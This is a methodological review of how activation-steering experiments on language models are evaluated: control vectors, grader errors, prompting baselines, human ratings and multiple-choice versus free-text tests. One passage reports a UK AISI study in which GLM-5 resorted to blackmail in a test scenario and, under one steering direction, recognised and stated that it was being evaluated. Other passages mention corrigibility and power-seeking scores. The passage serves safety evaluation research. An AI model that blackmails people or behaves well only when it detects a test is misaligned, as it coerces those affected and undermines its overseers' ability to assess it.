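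In 109 frozen settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 control vectors of each kind (norm-matched, divergence-matched and label-shuffled). The real vectors shifted the intended answer's probability by 12.4 points on average, while the controls' average shift was within 1.5 points of zero for every model and kind of control. But an average near zero can hide control vectors with large effects that cancel out. The real vector beat the top 2.5% of its norm-matched controls in about 96% of settings, of its divergence-matched controls in 84%, and of its label-shuffled controls in only 72%.

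The last figure may be partly due to shuffling not always removing the behaviour from the vector. If every pair of answers differed in the same way, swapping labels would only flip the sign of some differences. The average would be a shorter version of the real vector or its reverse, and rescaling would restore its full length. Real pairs are more varied, but a shuffled vector could still point partly along the behaviour or against it.

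Vectors built from unrelated sentences may be an even harder test. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, that the UK AI Security Institute tried this on the open-weight model GLM-5. The researchers wanted to know whether GLM-5 behaved well in a blackmail scenario because it recognised the scenario as a test. They built a vector to suppress that recognition, and controls from sentence pairs such as one in which a woman places a book on either the top or the bottom shelf.

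The book vector reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as the intended one. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it never did and often stated that it was being evaluated. Smith doesn't give the rates, so the size of either effect is unclear. If the summary is accurate, a change in blackmail under the intended vector isn't enough to show that recognising the test was the cause. The book vector may also have been a poor control, since it seems to have affected the recognition that the researchers wanted to suppress.

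A vector of random numbers can look much more neutral than one built from the difference between two real sentences. In a replication that its author calls rushed, the original vector from *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* lowered a model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33. A random vector gave 78 and 24. Random directions may have little to do with the features a model uses, whereas a difference between real sentences is built from those features. An evaluator who tests only random vectors could therefore conclude too easily that an effect is specific to the intended vector.

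Part of a gain can also appear in a control condition. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) presents DIRECTER, which makes a model attend more to the instructions in a prompt by scaling the stored activations for those words instead of adding a vector. On IFEval, where programs check whether a reply follows instructions such as avoiding a word, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.8%. When Kang and Kim scaled the activations for randomly chosen words in the prompt instead, accuracy was still 79.2%, give or take 1.1 points. So about 1.7 of the 4.3 points gained may have nothing to do with emphasising the right words.

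### A grader that only the intended vector fools

If the intended vector scores much higher than suitable controls, the difference probably isn't caused by a general disturbance of the model. But controls can't rule out grader errors that occur only on text produced with the intended vector. The table shows invented results for the earlier grader that checks only for coffee, with 100 replies in each condition.

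| Vector | Answers and mentions coffee | Mentions coffee only | Grader's score | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Random | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Coffee | 40 | 30 | 70% | 50% |

The coffee vector beats the random one by 65 points in the grader's scores, but the true difference is only 35. Testing more random vectors wouldn't expose the 30-point error, because none of them would produce the replies that the grader gets wrong. Only trusted labels for replies steered with the coffee vector can expose it.

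Raj's controls used multiple-choice probabilities, so they avoid this problem but provide no evidence about the free-text scores, where a judge could have made such errors.

If a random vector raises the grader's score, people should read the replies before concluding that the vector changed the behaviour. The grader may be passing broken text, and if so, some of the intended vector's passes could be wrong for the same reason.

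### Prompting as a second baseline

Beating the unsteered model doesn't show that steering is worth using, because a written instruction might work just as well. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most steer activations, but others include further training and two kinds of prompting. In the stronger kind, another model turns the target concept into a short instruction, which the researchers place before the question.

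One study plotted how clearly replies expressed the concept, scored from 0 to 2, against the average damage on 11 other measures. No steering method expressed the concept more clearly than the stronger prompt without causing more damage. A-PSR, a method that learns a vector and varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points, with damage averaging 12% of each measure's range. A-PSR beat prompting on the combined score from *AxBench*, but that score covers only concept, relevance and fluency, so counting more side effects changed the result of the comparison.

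The result doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the 11 measures. For each model, in over 99.8% of a million random weightings, no method beat the prompt on both concept and damage. With weightings that concentrated on a few measures, this fell to 92% for the larger model and 89% for the smaller one. The optimism from choosing λ doesn't explain the result either, since it favours steering by giving many of the methods 14 chances to beat the prompt's one setting. But some steering settings express the concept more strongly than the prompt, so a user who accepts the extra damage may still prefer them.

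Yang and colleagues also tested the smaller model on translated versions of the same instructions. The table shows the change in score from the unsteered model, both in English and on average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
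| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A grader that checked only for the concept would rate difference-in-means steering equally effective in all five languages, even though the steered replies strayed from the question more than twice as much in some languages as in others. With such a grader, changing the test prompts could change α even if λ and the vector stayed the same.

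Answer keys or programs score seven of the 11 measures of damage, so judge error can't affect those. GPT-4o-mini alone assigns the concept score; it doesn't see the question and is told to ignore coherence. Yang and colleagues cite the human check from *AxBench*, in which five people each rated 30 steered replies, as evidence that the judge's ratings are reliable. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about the same as people's ratings did with each other (0.57). The check included no unsteered replies and only six methods, so it can't show whether the judge was equally lenient across the conditions that SteerScope compares.

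### Human ratings of steered replies

DIRECTER is designed to prevent damage from strong steering. Before each token, it calculates the next-token probabilities with and without steering. It accepts the steered choice only if that token's unsteered probability is at least half that of the most likely unsteered token. Otherwise it steers fewer layers and tries again. If no steered choice passes, it uses the unsteered probabilities.

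Kang and Kim compared DIRECTER with PASTA, an older method that reduces the model's attention to everything except the instructions. On school mathematics problems with formatting rules, PASTA's standard setting raised the share of replies in the right format from 79.2% to 99.2%, but lowered the share with the right answer from 82.7% to 48.1%. A grader that checked only the format would have reported a gain of 20 percentage points. DIRECTER scored 99.1% for format and 86.9% for answers.

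For open-ended replies, GPT-4o-mini rated text quality from 1 to 5. The unsteered model averaged 4.39, DIRECTER 4.40 and a gentler version of PASTA 4.24. People also rated PASTA's replies below the unsteered model's, and DIRECTER's as comparable or sometimes better. This agreement makes it less likely that DIRECTER scored well because the judge can't detect damaged text. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether replies achieved the prompt's main goal, and DIRECTER scored 91.7% to the unsteered model's 84.8%. Ratings of overall quality don't give α for either condition, so auditing this seven-point gain would require human labels for the goal itself, on the same prompts in both conditions.

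### When multiple choice and free text disagree

Multiple-choice accuracy needs no judge, so it's a useful check on a judged result. But it measures something different, so steering can succeed on one and fail on the other even without grading errors.

Pres and colleagues give an example with a vector meant to make Llama 2 more corrigible (willing to accept changes from its developers). The steered model chose "Yes" when it was given two options and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

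Such gaps arise partly because a two-option score ignores everything else the model might write. Raj's score divides the probability of the intended answer by the combined probability of both answers. Suppose the intended answer has a probability of 2% without steering and the other answer has 6%, which gives a score of 25%. If steering changes both to 3%, the score doubles to 50%, even though the model would write something else 94% of the time.

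Errors also have more opportunity to build up in free text, because a long reply involves hundreds of decisions, each influenced by the vector and by the words the model has already written. A multiple-choice test ends after one decision, the choice of a letter, so it can't detect repetition or a reply that never ends.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to other abilities too. For the free-text test, Raj chose settings that met a 3-point limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks. With these settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on 64 school mathematics problems that the models had to work through in writing. Only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear decrease, but a program can check the answers, so judge error doesn't explain the average drop.

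Pres and colleagues tried a method that falls between multiple choice and free text scored by a judge. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it, and the researchers measured how likely each was with and without steering. A vector for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, made both kinds of continuation less likely. It reduced the likelihood of the opposing ones more, so a single score for the gap between them would have made the steering look slightly successful. The method needs no judge, but it measures the likelihood of text written by GPT-4, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a steered Llama might write something quite different.

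Newer studies meet some of their four requirements. Raj compares steered replies with unsteered ones, as do Yang and colleagues, who add prompting as a baseline. Both studies test free text, though Raj does so for only three of the seven behaviours. Yang and colleagues use one scale for 500 concepts, so their results can be compared across concepts if the judge is equally strict about each. Raj's scores are harder to compare across behaviours because each behaviour has its own rubric.

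Free-text tests still largely fail to meet the requirement to consider probabilities. In one of Pres and colleagues' tests of the myopia vector, the model had to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. Just before stating its preference, it gave "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" a probability of 39% each. Raj's free-text test always took the most likely token, so a near tie like this would look like a firm preference. Sampling several replies to each prompt and reporting each prompt's pass rate would reveal such ties, but it would also give the grader more replies to misgrade.
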